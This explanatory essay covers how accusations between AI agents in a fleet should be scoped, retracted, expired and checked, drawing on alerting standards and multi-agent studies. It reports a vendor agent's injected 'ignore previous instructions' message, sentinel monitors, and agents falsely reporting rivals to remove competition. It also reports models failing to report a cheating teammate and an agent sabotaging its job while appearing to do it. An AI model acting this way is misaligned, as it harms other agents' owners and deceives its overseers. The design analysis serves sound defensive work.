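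On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false alert throughout the state that a ballistic missile was on its way, ending with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The FCC, the US communications regulator, found that the employee who sent the alert had missed or misunderstood the instructions identifying the event as an exercise and believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The alert came from the right agency, so checking a signature would not have caught the error. CAP also requires senders to mark each message as real, an exercise or a test, but this employee would have marked it as real.

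Under CAP, software must process an alert even if it can't verify the signature, and it should tell the user about the problem. That is sensible for a tornado warning, since taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. In the fleet, an unverified accusation should reach the coordinator but should not restrict B.

### Scope and requested action

A limited scope reduces the harm from a wrong notice, provided the scope is right. On 31 January 2009, Google warned that almost every site in its search results "may harm your computer". The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009) reports that this lasted from 6:30 to 7:25 a.m. and that clicking on a result led to an error message. Miller (2009), in *Google Sees Malware Everywhere*, puts the duration at about 40 minutes.

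Google kept a list of harmful sites, and that morning's update contained the entry "/", which matched every web address. The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009) traces the faulty update to StopBadware, a non-profit. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Labeled My Site* (2009) quotes Google's explanation that Google maintains the list and StopBadware helps with the criteria.

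Google was entitled to issue such warnings, and most entries on the list may have been correct. Testing the list against a few well-known harmless sites would have exposed the bad entry before release. The fleet's collecting program could run a similar check by counting the agents that a notice would restrict. If it counted more than, say, five, it would deliver the notice but hold back the restriction until the coordinator confirmed it. A firm upper limit would be a mistake because a true warning may need a wide scope, for instance if an intruder has taken over the shared channel.

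A scope can also be too narrow. If A doesn't know that D handles backups, D may never see the warning and may overwrite the last good copy. The word "scope" can also be confusing, because in CAP it means the audience (public, restricted or private), while "area" means the places the hazard affects. A notice for agents needs both an audience and an affected area, because the coordinator has to read many notices that don't restrict its own actions.

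If a notice doesn't request an action, each recipient has to choose its own response, and some may overreact. CAP has a fixed list of responses, including "Shelter", "Evacuate" and "Monitor". Another, "Assess", means that recipients should evaluate the information. OASIS advises against using it in public warnings, but it would be a good default for an accusation among agents. Recipients may mistake a request for an order, much as agents accepted false claims that looked like company policy. The collecting program should therefore pass on only requests for steps that recipients are already allowed to take and can undo. The coordinator should decide whether to quarantine B.

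### The Agent Status Protocol

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting the condition of agents. Version 0.1, published in October 2026 as a draft for discussion, describes how the protocol should work but reports no trials.

In ASP, agents send short messages, called events, to a status server, which passes changes on to dashboards, coordinators and other programs. An event can report whether an agent is running, how healthy it is, how its tasks are going, whether it is its turn to speak in a conversation and whether it is under any restriction. This last category, called governance, has five states: normal, sandboxed (working with reduced permissions), under review, policy violation and quarantined.

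Each event has an identifier, and the server ignores copies of events it has already processed. Two monitors that report the same incident still send two different events. Each sender also numbers its events about a given agent. If event 8 arrives before event 7, the server adds event 7 to the history but doesn't let it overwrite the newer state.

The server records the source of every event: the agent itself, a supervisor program, a guardrail (a program that checks what agents do), an operator, another agent or the server. If agent A reports that agent B keeps failing to answer, but B reports that it is healthy, the server shows both reports side by side without choosing between them. Observers should highlight the contradiction. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several independent peers should together be able to change an agent's recorded health. If the server allowed this, it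 would need a way to check that the peers are independent.

In this system, A could not put B under review, because only B, a guardrail or an operator can set B's governance state. A would have to convince one of them. Operators rank above guardrails, which rank above the agent concerned. Only a decision of equal or higher rank can end a restriction, so an intruder who controlled B couldn't lift a quarantine imposed by a guardrail or operator. The ranking determines whose decision counts, but that decision may still be wrong.

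Suppose that a sentinel, an agent that watches the others, suspects B of obeying instructions that an attacker planted in a document. The sentinel puts B under review and gives a short reason code, and it can add a confidence score. The coordinator compares the sentinel's alert with alerts from other sentinels and with B's recent condition, and may question B directly. It then quarantines B, sandboxes it, or returns it to normal. After a quarantine, other programs stop giving B work, and the operator can cancel B's credential for sending events.

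Even the first step can do harm, because the draft defines "under review" as suspended until an operator has reviewed the case. A sentinel's mistake could stop B's work before the coordinator has seen the alert. The draft also doesn't say whether a sentinel may put B under review again after the coordinator has cleared it. If it may, a delayed alert could suspend B a second time for the same incident, because the numbering doesn't order events from different senders. If it may not, sentinels could no longer act against B at all.

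Agents can also face restrictions without being accused of anything. Gosmar and colleagues suggest that if a sentinel crashes, the coordinator could sandbox the agents that sentinel was watching until someone restores the monitoring. In a fleet with a single sentinel, one crash would restrict every agent.

Quarantine has no expiry date in ASP, so an innocent agent would remain isolated until someone reviewed its case. A quarantine can also be lost by accident. If the operator cancels an agent's credential, the agent can't send events, so the server marks it as unreachable. After a period of silence (the draft recommends 24 hours), the server may discard the agent's live state, and the draft has no rule that preserves the quarantine when this happens. The server should keep a history of events, but a program that read only the current state might no longer see that the agent was in quarantine.

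### Privacy and evidence

ASP events must not contain prompts, agents' output or user data. This keeps the status server from becoming a second store of confidential text, so a company can let more programs read from the server. But a program that receives the code "suspected-prompt-injection" and a confidence of 0.92 cannot check either.

An agent may correctly suspect an attack but give it the wrong code. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests, the better model flagged 44 of 50 identity attacks, such as impersonation, but put only 8 of the 50 in the right category. A coordinator that saw only the code would often look for the wrong problem.

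The alerts in Gosmar and Dahl's own prototype take the opposite approach. Three agents plan a trip to New York while a sentinel reads everything they post. When the vendor agent told the others to ignore their previous instructions and book a nonrefundable ticket, the sentinel raised an alert with the full message, the rule the message had broken and a model's explanation. The coordinator quarantined the vendor 14 seconds after that message, but the vendor had already posted two more.

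Anyone who reads this alert can judge the accusation. But the sentinel also posts its alerts in the shared channel, and this one repeated the attacker's sentence in full three times, so an agent that had ignored the original could still have obeyed a copy. One of the vendor's later messages contained a phone number and an email address, and an alert in the same format would have repeated both. The alert also lacks an identifier, a scope and an expiry, so there would be no simple way to withdraw it in a later message.

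An agent that quotes an attack in order to report it can be flagged as an attacker itself. The prototype's text rules flagged 50 of 500 harmless messages, all of which contained typical phrases from attacks. Gosmar and Dahl had deliberately included quotations of attacks among the harmless messages. The same rules would flag an agent that quoted the vendor's sentence in a warning, and the coordinator's policy is to quarantine flagged senders.

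The better model raised fewer false alarms per attack it caught, but it flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. At that rate, 60 agents each sending ten harmless messages an hour would set off about 68 false alerts an hour. Ordinary messages would probably set off fewer, because many of the harmless test messages were written to look suspicious. But if each alert put its sender under review, even a much lower rate would interrupt a lot of work.

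Including a pointer to the log entry and a digest of it avoids most of these problems. The alert doesn't repeat the attack, and only the coordinator and others with permission can open the entry. ASP allows this, because organisations can add their own fields to an event and servers must pass them on. Organisations could add an expiry the same way, but the server wouldn't enforce it. Agents without access to the log would still have to trust the judgment of those with access.

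### A record on the recipient's side

Even a careful notice can't determine what its recipients believe. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that each agent keep a record of its beliefs, meaning the claims it stores and acts on. The record holds each belief's strength, uncertainty, evidence and source reliability, plus a score for how open the belief is to manipulation. A program called a cognitive firewall blocks or limits large belief changes that have little supporting evidence and exploit that openness.

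A second safeguard limits the influence of agreement within a group. The program multiplies the weight of the group's opinion by a number γ between 0 and 1, which falls if the sources depend on one another, the evidence is weak, the agents seem to be coordinating or all the agreement comes from one cluster. If 58 agents repeated A's accusation, γ should be close to 0 and their agreement would hardly matter. This works only if the program can tell that the 58 posts have a common origin, which requires something like the first-observer field.

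In a test of deception with images and text, the prototype reduced the share of unsafe responses from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks through tools and memory, unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time, while the prototype let none through. Neither test measured what happens when many agents repeat one claim.

The belief record has no expiry, so a false belief could last until new evidence arrived. But the record lists the evidence for each belief, so if A had to withdraw notice A-17, a program could find everything an agent had concluded from it.

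### Withdrawing a notice

A retraction is a message that withdraws an earlier notice and reaches those who received it. In CAP, an update replaces an earlier message and a cancellation withdraws it. Each refers to the earlier message by its sender, identifier and time. OASIS describes how a cancellation might work after a false alarm. Telephone systems still delivering the alert would stop, broadcasters would announce the cancellation, and highway signs would return to normal.

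There is less agreement about how to end an alert in practice. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for organisations that publish CAP alerts, recommends letting an alert expire if possible. Its second choice is an update that has the response "All Clear" and expires soon, and its last is a cancellation. But according to a draft note posted to an OASIS mailing list in 2019, people have used cancellations for different purposes. Some recipients look only for cancellations, so they could miss an all-clear sent as an update.

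"Cancelled" is also ambiguous when the notice accused an agent, because it could mean that the danger has passed or that there never was any. If the maintenance schedule explains what B did, whoever retracts the notice should state that the accusation was wrong and cite the schedule. Otherwise other agents may still believe that B attempted sabotage and was stopped.

In STIX, only the author of a record can revoke it, and revocation is permanent. The author-only rule would prevent B from revoking an accusation against itself, but it would also prevent the coordinator from revoking A's notice if A had crashed or been taken over by an intruder. The fleet would do better with ASP's rule that a higher authority can lift a restriction.

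A retraction also has to arrive quickly. In Hawaii, the US Pacific Command soon verified that there was no missile, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The alert went out at 8:07 a.m. and the first official correction appeared on social media at 8:20, according to Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The FCC reported that the mistake was discovered very quickly, but that the correction took 38 minutes to go out through the alerting system, so people who relied on that system had to wait until about 8:45.

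Finding out the truth took only a small part of that time. A fleet could reduce the rest by preparing a retraction with each notice and sending it through the same channel. Delays matter even more if agents act on what they read without asking anyone. If they checked the channel every half hour, all of them would read a false alert that stayed up for 38 minutes.

The retraction must also reach the agents that heard the claim from others. With a limit of two hops and five random recipients per sender, A's notice reaches about 24 agents. If A's retraction spread in the same way, it would also reach about 24, but only about 10 of them would have received the original notice. The software should therefore record every recipient, including those reached through relays, and send each one the retraction directly, exempt from forwarding caps.

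Some copies will survive in agents' notes, as they did in the search for the invented contact list. If each note includes the identifier A-17, the agent's software can look up the current status before the agent acts on it. Google advises publishers to remove ended alerts from their feeds after, for example, 24 to 48 hours. If agents' retractions were removed on that schedule, an agent that had been switched off for three days could still have A's accusation in its memory but find no trace of the retraction, so retractions among agents have to stay available for as long as any agent might remember the claim.

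### When a true warning expires

An expiry date limits the damage if nobody retracts a notice. In the STIX format, an indicator is a pattern that helps to detect an attack. Each indicator must have a start date, but the end date is optional. In a 2015 email discussion about the format's design, OASIS's *Top-level Sighting Object from last meeting*, one participant asked whether reports against an indicator would have to continue forever, and another replied that indicators should have a lifespan.

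Systems differ in how they treat a notice with no end date. In STIX, the indicator has no time limit. In CAP, each recipient may decide when the alert lapses. Elastic's *Custom Threat Intelligence*, the documentation for a security product, describes a default period after which such indicators expire. If agents handled missing dates this differently, some would still be refusing B's requests after others had resumed normal work. A fleet therefore needs a single default expiry period, preferably a short one.

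The issue time lets agents recognise an old notice, but it doesn't show when the reported event happened, so the notice should state that time too. A relaying agent could make an old accusation look new by writing a new notice with a new issue time. Agents should therefore count the expiry period from the original notice, however often they pass it on.

Expiry suits hazards that end by themselves, such as storms. An accusation doesn't become less true with time. If A is right that an intruder controls B, the intruder can read the notice too and wait for it to expire at 04:00. D would then overwrite the last good copy.

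Suppose the coordinator takes two hours on average to examine a notice, and is equally likely to get to it at any moment. A notice that lasts two hours would then expire unexamined 37% of the time, and one that lasts six hours only 5% of the time. If B is innocent and the coordinator clears it on examining the notice, the longer period extends the average restriction from 76 to 114 minutes. With these invented numbers, six hours seems the better choice if the restriction is mild. The advantage disappears if many notices are never examined, because each innocent agent named in one stays restricted for the full six hours.

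If notices can be renewed, they can start with a shorter expiry period. Half an hour before expiry, the collecting program could remind the coordinator that nobody has examined the notice. To renew it, an agent would have to look at the evidence again and record what it checked. Reposts and replies of "agreed" would not count, because otherwise a crowd could keep a false accusation in force indefinitely. Agents other than A should also be able to renew the notice, because an intruder might have disabled A.

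The program should renew the notice itself, keeping the original issue time and evidence, so that A doesn't have to post the warning again. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests, a check for suspicious behaviour flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question. Such a check could also flag an agent that kept repeating a true warning as an attacker.

If nobody responds, the program could renew the notice once automatically. With two periods of two hours, the share of notices that expire unexamined would fall from 37% to 14%. After the second period, B could resume its ordinary work, but agents would still need the coordinator's permission to destroy the last good copy of a backup. If D tried to overwrite that copy, it would see that A's warning had expired unexamined. Keeping the copy uses some storage, but if A's warning was true, that copy might be the only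 one left.

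## False accusations and the reliability of reporters

Until the coordinator examines notice A-17, B works under suspicion for something it may not have done. A wrong warning about an overheating server leads to little more than an inspection, but one about B can make B lose its work and B's owner lose the results, whether or not an AI agent can itself be wronged. If A and B compete for the same jobs, A also benefits from the accusation, because it gets more of them while other agents avoid B.

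### Mistakes, relays and lies

A false accusation can be an honest mistake, a claim passed on carelessly, or a lie, and the recipient may see the same words in each case.

Honest mistakes are common because it is hard to work out which agent caused a problem. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, compared eight methods of finding the responsible agent in 1,228 failed runs. The best method named the right agent in 66.8% of runs, averaged over five sets of tests. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Anyone who judged by the final answer alone could have blamed an agent that had only repeated the error. These runs were known to have failed, whereas an agent that accuses another may also be wrong about whether anything happened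 at all.

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how often an AI auditor carelessly relays a false alarm. Six agents handled a simulated product in turn, from raw material to shop, and each filed a report. A separate model, the auditor, then read the reports and decided whether there was a defect and where it began. In 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with one model in the chain and 62.6% with another. The auditor often just repeated the alarm, though its verdict would look like an independent opinion.

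Lies are hard to recognise by their form. *Sandi* (2024), a proposal for holding message senders accountable, concedes that no reputation system can tell valid reports from those of employees who report every message from a competing company. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) separates reports meant to harm a person, such as a fake bomb threat that sends armed police to someone's home, from reports meant to make a platform unable to recognise true ones.

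The categories can also overlap. In *Bonik Somiti* (2026), 36 online sellers in Bangladesh describe attacks on their reputations, and 13 of them mention misunderstandings with buyers as a cause. One seller says a buyer and his friends mass-reported the shop's page after such a misunderstanding. The buyer may have believed the complaint, but the friends had probably bought nothing.

A record of past reports can limit false accusations but can't eliminate them. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) analyses a mathematical model in which clients rate a provider. In this model, a malicious client can file roughly as many false complaints as the provider would believe a normal client could file by mistake, but filing significantly more would expose the client.

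### When a report is enough to remove a rival

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested how competing agents use reports in three simulated environments. In the first, agents advertised products and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake whose stock would collapse if they overfished. Each environment had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent could report another for breaking them. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting eight times with different random seeds.

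Half the agents in every simulation were misaligned, and Ye and Steinhardt produced these "bad" agents in four ways. They trained one kind on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They gave the other three kinds only instructions, telling one to win at all costs, one to look for ways to remove competitors, and one to use reports to remove them. Combining the four kinds of bad agent with the three environments gave 12 settings.

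At first, any report removed its target immediately. With the specially trained bad agents, reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot environments. Nobody had trained the bad agents to misuse reports, but some did and wrote down their reasons. One reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. An agent that overfishes takes from everyone, so a selfish agent gains by reporting a real offender. Agents instructed to win at all costs made false reports there too, and within three rounds those reports had removed most of the fleet. A possible motive is therefore a reason to check a report but not to dismiss it. Rivals can be the best witnesses because they watch each other closely.

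Some of the "false" reports may have been true. A language model classified which agents had broken the rules, and it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a more expensive model found. These omissions could make the reporters look less accurate than they were, but they can't explain the agents that stated a commercial motive.

### Five ways of acting on a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the rule that removes every reported agent Naive, and they compared it with four others.

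Under Checked, a small language model looks at the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason. It answers 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for no violation. Only a 1 removes the target. An unsuccessful accuser loses nothing and can try again in the next round. If each check independently had a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a false report, an innocent agent that went through 15 checks would have a 54% chance of being removed.

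Backfire adds a penalty to Checked. If the check rejects a report, the system removes the reporter.

RepVote keeps a reliability score for each reporter:

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that checks have confirmed and *f* is the number they have rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a new agent a score of 2/3. When an agent reports a target, the system adds the agent's score to a running total for that target. Once the total reaches 2/3, the system runs a check, updates the scores of all the agents that contributed and resets the total. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent whose score has fallen below 2/3 needs support from other agents' reports.

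EscRepVote makes each false report more expensive than the last. The first adds *k* to the bottom of the fraction, the second 2*k* and the third 3*k*:

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Ye and Steinhardt used *k* = 3. They also analysed an asymmetric rule without escalation, in which every false report adds *k*. The three versions treat a reporter with two valid and three false reports as follows.

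| Updating rule | Calculation | Reliability | Such reporters needed for a check | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 4 / (3 + 2 + 3) | 0.50 | 2 | 6 |
| Asymmetric | 4 / (3 + 2 + 9) | 0.29 | 3 | 18 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 4 / (3 + 2 + 18) | 0.17 | 4 | 36 |

The last column counts all of the reporter's valid reports, including the two it already has.

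Under the escalating rule, an agent can't keep making up for lies with true reports indefinitely. An agent that wants to keep its score at 2/3 or above over 300 reports can make up to 100 false ones under the symmetric rule, 42 under the asymmetric rule and 9 under the escalating rule. If it lies at any steady rate, however low, its score under the escalating rule approaches zero.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by how many violators each one removed relative to the number of compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

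| Mechanism | Lowest score in 12 settings | Highest score | Times in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first more often, but only where the bad agents had instructions or hints to misuse reports, because those agents lied so much that they were removed. With the specially trained agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result. It removes good agents after a single mistake, either their own or the checking model's. A company that doesn't know what kind of liar to expect would be safer with EscRepVote. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

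Small differences in score are weak evidence that one mechanism is better than another. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again with four seeds to test different values of *k*, it scored 3.40 in a setting where it had scored 2.76 with eight seeds. There is stronger evidence that keeping some record of reliability helps, because both mechanisms that did so scored at least 1.25 in every setting.

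### Relays that count as witnesses

Four reporters with a score of 0.17 each have a total of 0.70, which is enough to trigger a check. The total doesn't depend on whether the four observed anything independently. If A, D, E and F all had this score, and D, E and F only reposted A's accusation, they would have the same effect as three more witnesses. The total also carries over between rounds, so a single agent with a score of 0.17 could apparently reach the threshold by repeating its accusation in four rounds.

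The check limits the damage. Relays can force a check of B, but B stays unless the check finds a violation. If the company skipped the check and restricted agents according to the total, 58 reposts by new agents would give B a total of almost 39, which is 58 times the threshold.

Relays can also distort the reliability scores. Because the system updates every contributor's score after a check, an agent can repost accusations that it expects to succeed and get credit for valid reports without observing anything. Under EscRepVote, six of these reports would offset one lie. The collecting program could prevent this by giving credit or blame only to agents that contributed their own observations.

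Ratings that nobody checks are more vulnerable. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 with a confidence of zero, which distinguishes it from an agent that many others found mediocre. One rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.458, but by the same formula 58 ratings of zero would lower it to 0.04. If all 58 were relays of A's post, B's score would have fallen that far because of a single observation.

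In simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that gave everyone the worst rating did almost no harm while they were a minority, but when they approached half the population, the service flagged nearly all the honest agents as bad. EscRepVote worked better than chance even when half the agents were bad, probably because it checks an accusation against what the target did rather than against other agents' opinions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that most language models could cope with two colluding agents that praised each other and slandered the rest, but this is a much easier test than a population that is half dishonest.

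Keeping reports independent may matter more than knowing which reporters are reliable. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, simulated 100 agents that voted on what to accept into a shared knowledge base. Weighting votes by reputation made the accepted entries more accurate by 3.2 percentage points with a moderate number of troublesome agents and by 6.9 points under heavier stress. Accuracy improved by 8.2 to 8.6 points when agents had to commit to a vote before seeing anyone else's. The simulated agents followed preset types of behaviour, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

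### Penalties and honest reporters

Many agents don't report misconduct even when they would face no penalty for a false report. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, a teammate openly admitted to cheating, and the other agents could mention this in their final report to the user. The two Claude models mentioned it in 87% to 97% of reports, and the five other models in 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat made little difference; 31% reported the cheat, compared with 29% otherwise.

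A penalty could make such agents report even less, and the experiments by Ye and Steinhardt don't settle whether it would. The instructions told agents that a report could get its target banned but didn't mention any penalty for the reporter. The results therefore show how well the mechanisms filter reports, but little about how agents would behave if they knew the rules.

Honest observers of rare offences would suffer most. In the backup example, about 85% of a careful observer's reports of sabotage are wrong. After one true report and six false ones, A's score would be 0.30 under RepVote and 0.04 under EscRepVote, so the system would treat a fairly careful agent as a habitual liar. Even if an agent is right 95% of the time, its score would fall below 2/3 with its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports. Few agents would have filed that many reports in 15 rounds, so the simulations were unlikely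 to reveal the problem.

The solution is to score the probability the reporter stated. A's notice gave a probability of about 15% for sabotage, and if such notices prove right 15% of the time, A is a good reporter. One method is to set the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. If B turns out to be innocent, A's penalty is 0.02 for a claim of 15%, but would have been 0.90 for a claim of 95%. An agent keeps its average penalty lowest by stating the probability it believes, so it has no reason to exaggerate or to stay silent about a mere suspicion. The company would need to check a random sample of notices, because checking only the alarming ones would distort the record.

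An inconclusive check should not change the reporter's score. The mechanisms in the experiments treat a report as valid only if the checking model finds a clear violation, so an honest report about an unclear case apparently lowers the score as much as a lie. Old mistakes should also count less over time. In Cairn, a rating loses half its weight every three days, though decay this fast would also let a lying agent recover its score by waiting.

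### Newcomers, discredited reporters and new names

A new agent has no track record, and designers disagree about how much to trust it. Ye and Steinhardt let it trigger a check on its own. Johnson gives newcomers the lowest voting weight and doesn't let them dispute an entry until they have earned a reputation. These limits protect the group from accounts created just to make accusations, but in the fleet, a new agent may be the only witness to a break-in.

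Trusting newcomers also gives agents with low scores a reason to rejoin under new names. An agent with a score of 0.17 could return with a score of 0.67 and have almost four times as much influence. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) calls this whitewashing and notes that it is most attractive where rejoining is easy. Reid and colleagues therefore make persistent identity a condition for any system that tracks agents' conduct. Johnson adds that an agent without lasting memory may not know it is under a sanction, so the software has to enforce the sanction every time.

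Attaching the score to the owner would remove most of the benefit of giving an agent a new name. But an owner's agents can differ greatly in reliability, and a single agent can become much more or less reliable when the owner changes its model. A sensible compromise is to limit the combined influence of each owner's agents, but keep a separate record for each agent and start a new record when its model changes.

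A reporter with a low reliability score may still be right. Suppose A has a score of 0.17 and sees an intruder delete the last backup. Under EscRepVote, A's first report would not trigger a check. But if A cites a log entry, anyone with access can read it, and A's past mistakes don't affect its contents. A low score is therefore a poor reason to discard a notice that comes with evidence. Reliability scores are useful mainly for claims that nobody can check directly and for deciding which notices to examine first.

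The system should also check some reports from low-scoring agents at random. Under RepVote and EscRepVote, a score changes only after a check, so an agent that no longer triggers checks cannot show that it has improved. Chard and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations. The service identified liars almost perfectly when agents could use any other agent regardless of its score. But when agents refused to deal with low-rated agents, the service received too few new ratings to identify liars, and a detection measure with a maximum of 1 fell from 1.00 to 0.07.

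Reputation scores can penalize an agent for being right when the group is wrong. In Johnson's design, an agent loses reputation when its vote differs from the final decision. If 58 agents wrongly decided that B was a saboteur, the one agent that had read the maintenance schedule and voted against them would lose reputation. A reporter's score should depend only on a later check of its report against the evidence.

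### What the accused is owed

In the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, an agent could be banned without seeing the accusation against it. The model that checked reports read the reporter's reason but no reply from the accused agent. The other agents saw a list of banned agents, which did not name the accusers.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people affected by an AI-backed decision should be able to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy. Some proposals extend parts of these protections to agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that someone verify a reported breach before others restrict the agent's standing. The restriction would be proportionate to the breach, and the agent's standing would be restored once it had made amends. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes temporarily quarantining an AI person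 suspected of serious harm, then giving it a trial with a representative.

A company that never asks B why it switched off the check will make more mistakes, because B may be the only one in the channel that knows. The case for a hearing therefore holds whether or not agents have rights.

#### Sight of the evidence

B can answer the accusation "B switched off the check at 01:58, entry e1" by pointing to the maintenance schedule. If the accusation is only "B is a saboteur", B can do little except deny it, and the denial is weak evidence of innocence because a guilty agent would deny it too.

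Whoever judges the case also needs the evidence. Arslan deleted the clause in the agents' reports that named the step where they suspected the fault began, and left the observations unchanged. With one of the two chain models, this raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% when the agents' suspicions were wrong, and lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when they were right. When the auditor read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the true origin in 60.3% of the cases in which no agent had suspected it. The clause also misled more capable auditors. GPT-5 was right in 5.0% of such cases with the clause and 28.1% without it.

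The suspicion helps when the agents are reliable, so Arslan doesn't recommend always deleting it. The collecting program could keep the suspicion in a separate field and show the coordinator the evidence first, so that the coordinator forms a view from the log before comparing it with A's.

Telling the accused agent, B, everything about a report carries two risks. If an intruder controls B, showing it entry e1 reveals which log to erase, so the program should first store a copy that B can't change. B could also retaliate against A if it knew A had complained. *Sandi* protects the privacy of a single reporter but lets the sender detect when several recipients report together. A similar rule would let B see the evidence and learn whether it faces an organised campaign, while only the coordinator knows A's name. This protection is weak if A was the only agent watching, because B could then guess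 who complained.

#### A reply that travels with the accusation

A reply in the shared channel may never reach agents that heard the accusation elsewhere, so the notice should have a field for B's reply, such as "scheduled maintenance, see the calendar entry for 01:45". The collecting program would add the reply to every later copy of the notice and send it to earlier recipients, as it would a retraction, without waiting for the coordinator to decide the case. B should be allowed only one reply, which it could update when there is new evidence, because otherwise it could flood the channel in its own defence.

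The order in which agents speak also affects their accuracy. *POIROT* tested teams whose members voted on which component had caused a failure. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points when each agent first wrote its own account of what it and the others had done. It then fell by 12.9 points when the agents read one another's accounts before voting.

The largest losses came in a simulated trading firm, where accuracy fell by 49 points for two of the three models. One data feed contained financial results from the future, which looked alarming but had not caused the failure. After reading that most of their colleagues suspected the analyst who used the feed, many agents added that analyst to their votes. Even letting agents question one another did not bring accuracy back to the level of the independent votes. The coordinator should therefore collect B's account and the witnesses'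 accounts separately, and share them only once it has them all.

B's account could be self-serving. In one comparison, Arslan's agents identified a fault's origin in 6.1% of cases when it began in their own company and 37.2% when it began in another. The gap came from the agents' position in the chain rather than from favoring their own side, and a similar pattern appeared when one company ran every step. But those agents had nothing to lose, and an agent facing removal might lie. In the trading test, one agent undermined its job while appearing to do it, and the teams almost never caught it. A reply is another claim for the coordinator to check, and the coordinator shouldn't lift a restriction because of a reply alone.

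Some of the accused can't reply. B may be switched off or in quarantine, so its owner or another agent needs the right to answer for it, and nobody should treat its silence as a confession. A person outside the system is worse off. The defamatory email that Shapira and colleagues describe went to Ash's whole mailing list, and the person it named had no way to reply to the same readers. Agents should need a human's approval before they send an accusation against a person to anyone but the coordinator.

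#### Correcting what agents remember

A false accusation can keep causing harm even after its retraction reaches every recipient. D may have noted "don't accept files from B" without recording why. A search for notice A-17 would not find that line, so D would keep refusing B's files after the coordinator had cleared B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires both memories and messages to carry provenance. D would therefore have to keep the identifier A-17 with its own conclusion about B's files as well as with the accusation.

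Reputation scores also need to be corrected. If 58 relays had lowered B's Cairn score to 0.04 and nobody corrected it, the score would take about two weeks to return to 0.40 through the fading of old ratings alone. Cairn keeps every rating in a permanent log, so its operators could recalculate B's score without the mistaken ratings. Agents that had saved the old score would still have to look up the new one. Chard and colleagues advise agents to treat any saved score as an observation from a particular time and to check the current score before acting.

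## Deciding when a notice justifies quarantine or shutdown

Correcting B's reputation does not recover the hours B lost while under suspicion. A coordinator that waited for certainty would avoid such losses, but the backups might be gone before it acted. The coordinator therefore needs a rule for how much evidence justifies each response, from a quick check to stopping the whole fleet.

### Why one alarm should not stop every agent

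The simplest rule is to stop everything as soon as any agent raises an alarm. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance per day of raising a false alarm. A team of three would stop needlessly on 3% of days, which a company might accept. In a fleet of 60, the chance that no agent raises a false alarm is 0.99^60, or 55%, so the fleet would stop needlessly on 45% of days. A fleet of 600 would stop almost every day.

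Making the agents more careful would hardly be enough, because limiting the fleet to about one needless stop a year would allow each of the 60 agents only one false alarm every 60 years.

The company could instead wait for several alarms on the same day.

| Alarms needed for a stop | Days with a needless stop, if alarms are independent | If other agents repeat every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
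| 2 | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 2% | 45% |

Requiring more than one alarm before a quarantine or shutdown has no benefit if agents repeat each other's alarms, because any first alarm soon becomes two or three. A faulty log has much the same effect when it misleads all the agents that read it, because they raise the same false alarm.

Two alarms on the same day may be unrelated, so the coordinator should count only alarms about the same claim together. If every false alarm named another agent at random, two of the 60 agents would falsely accuse the same one on about 0.3% of days, or about once a year. Real mistakes probably cluster more than that, since one harmless act that looks odd can mislead every agent that sees it.

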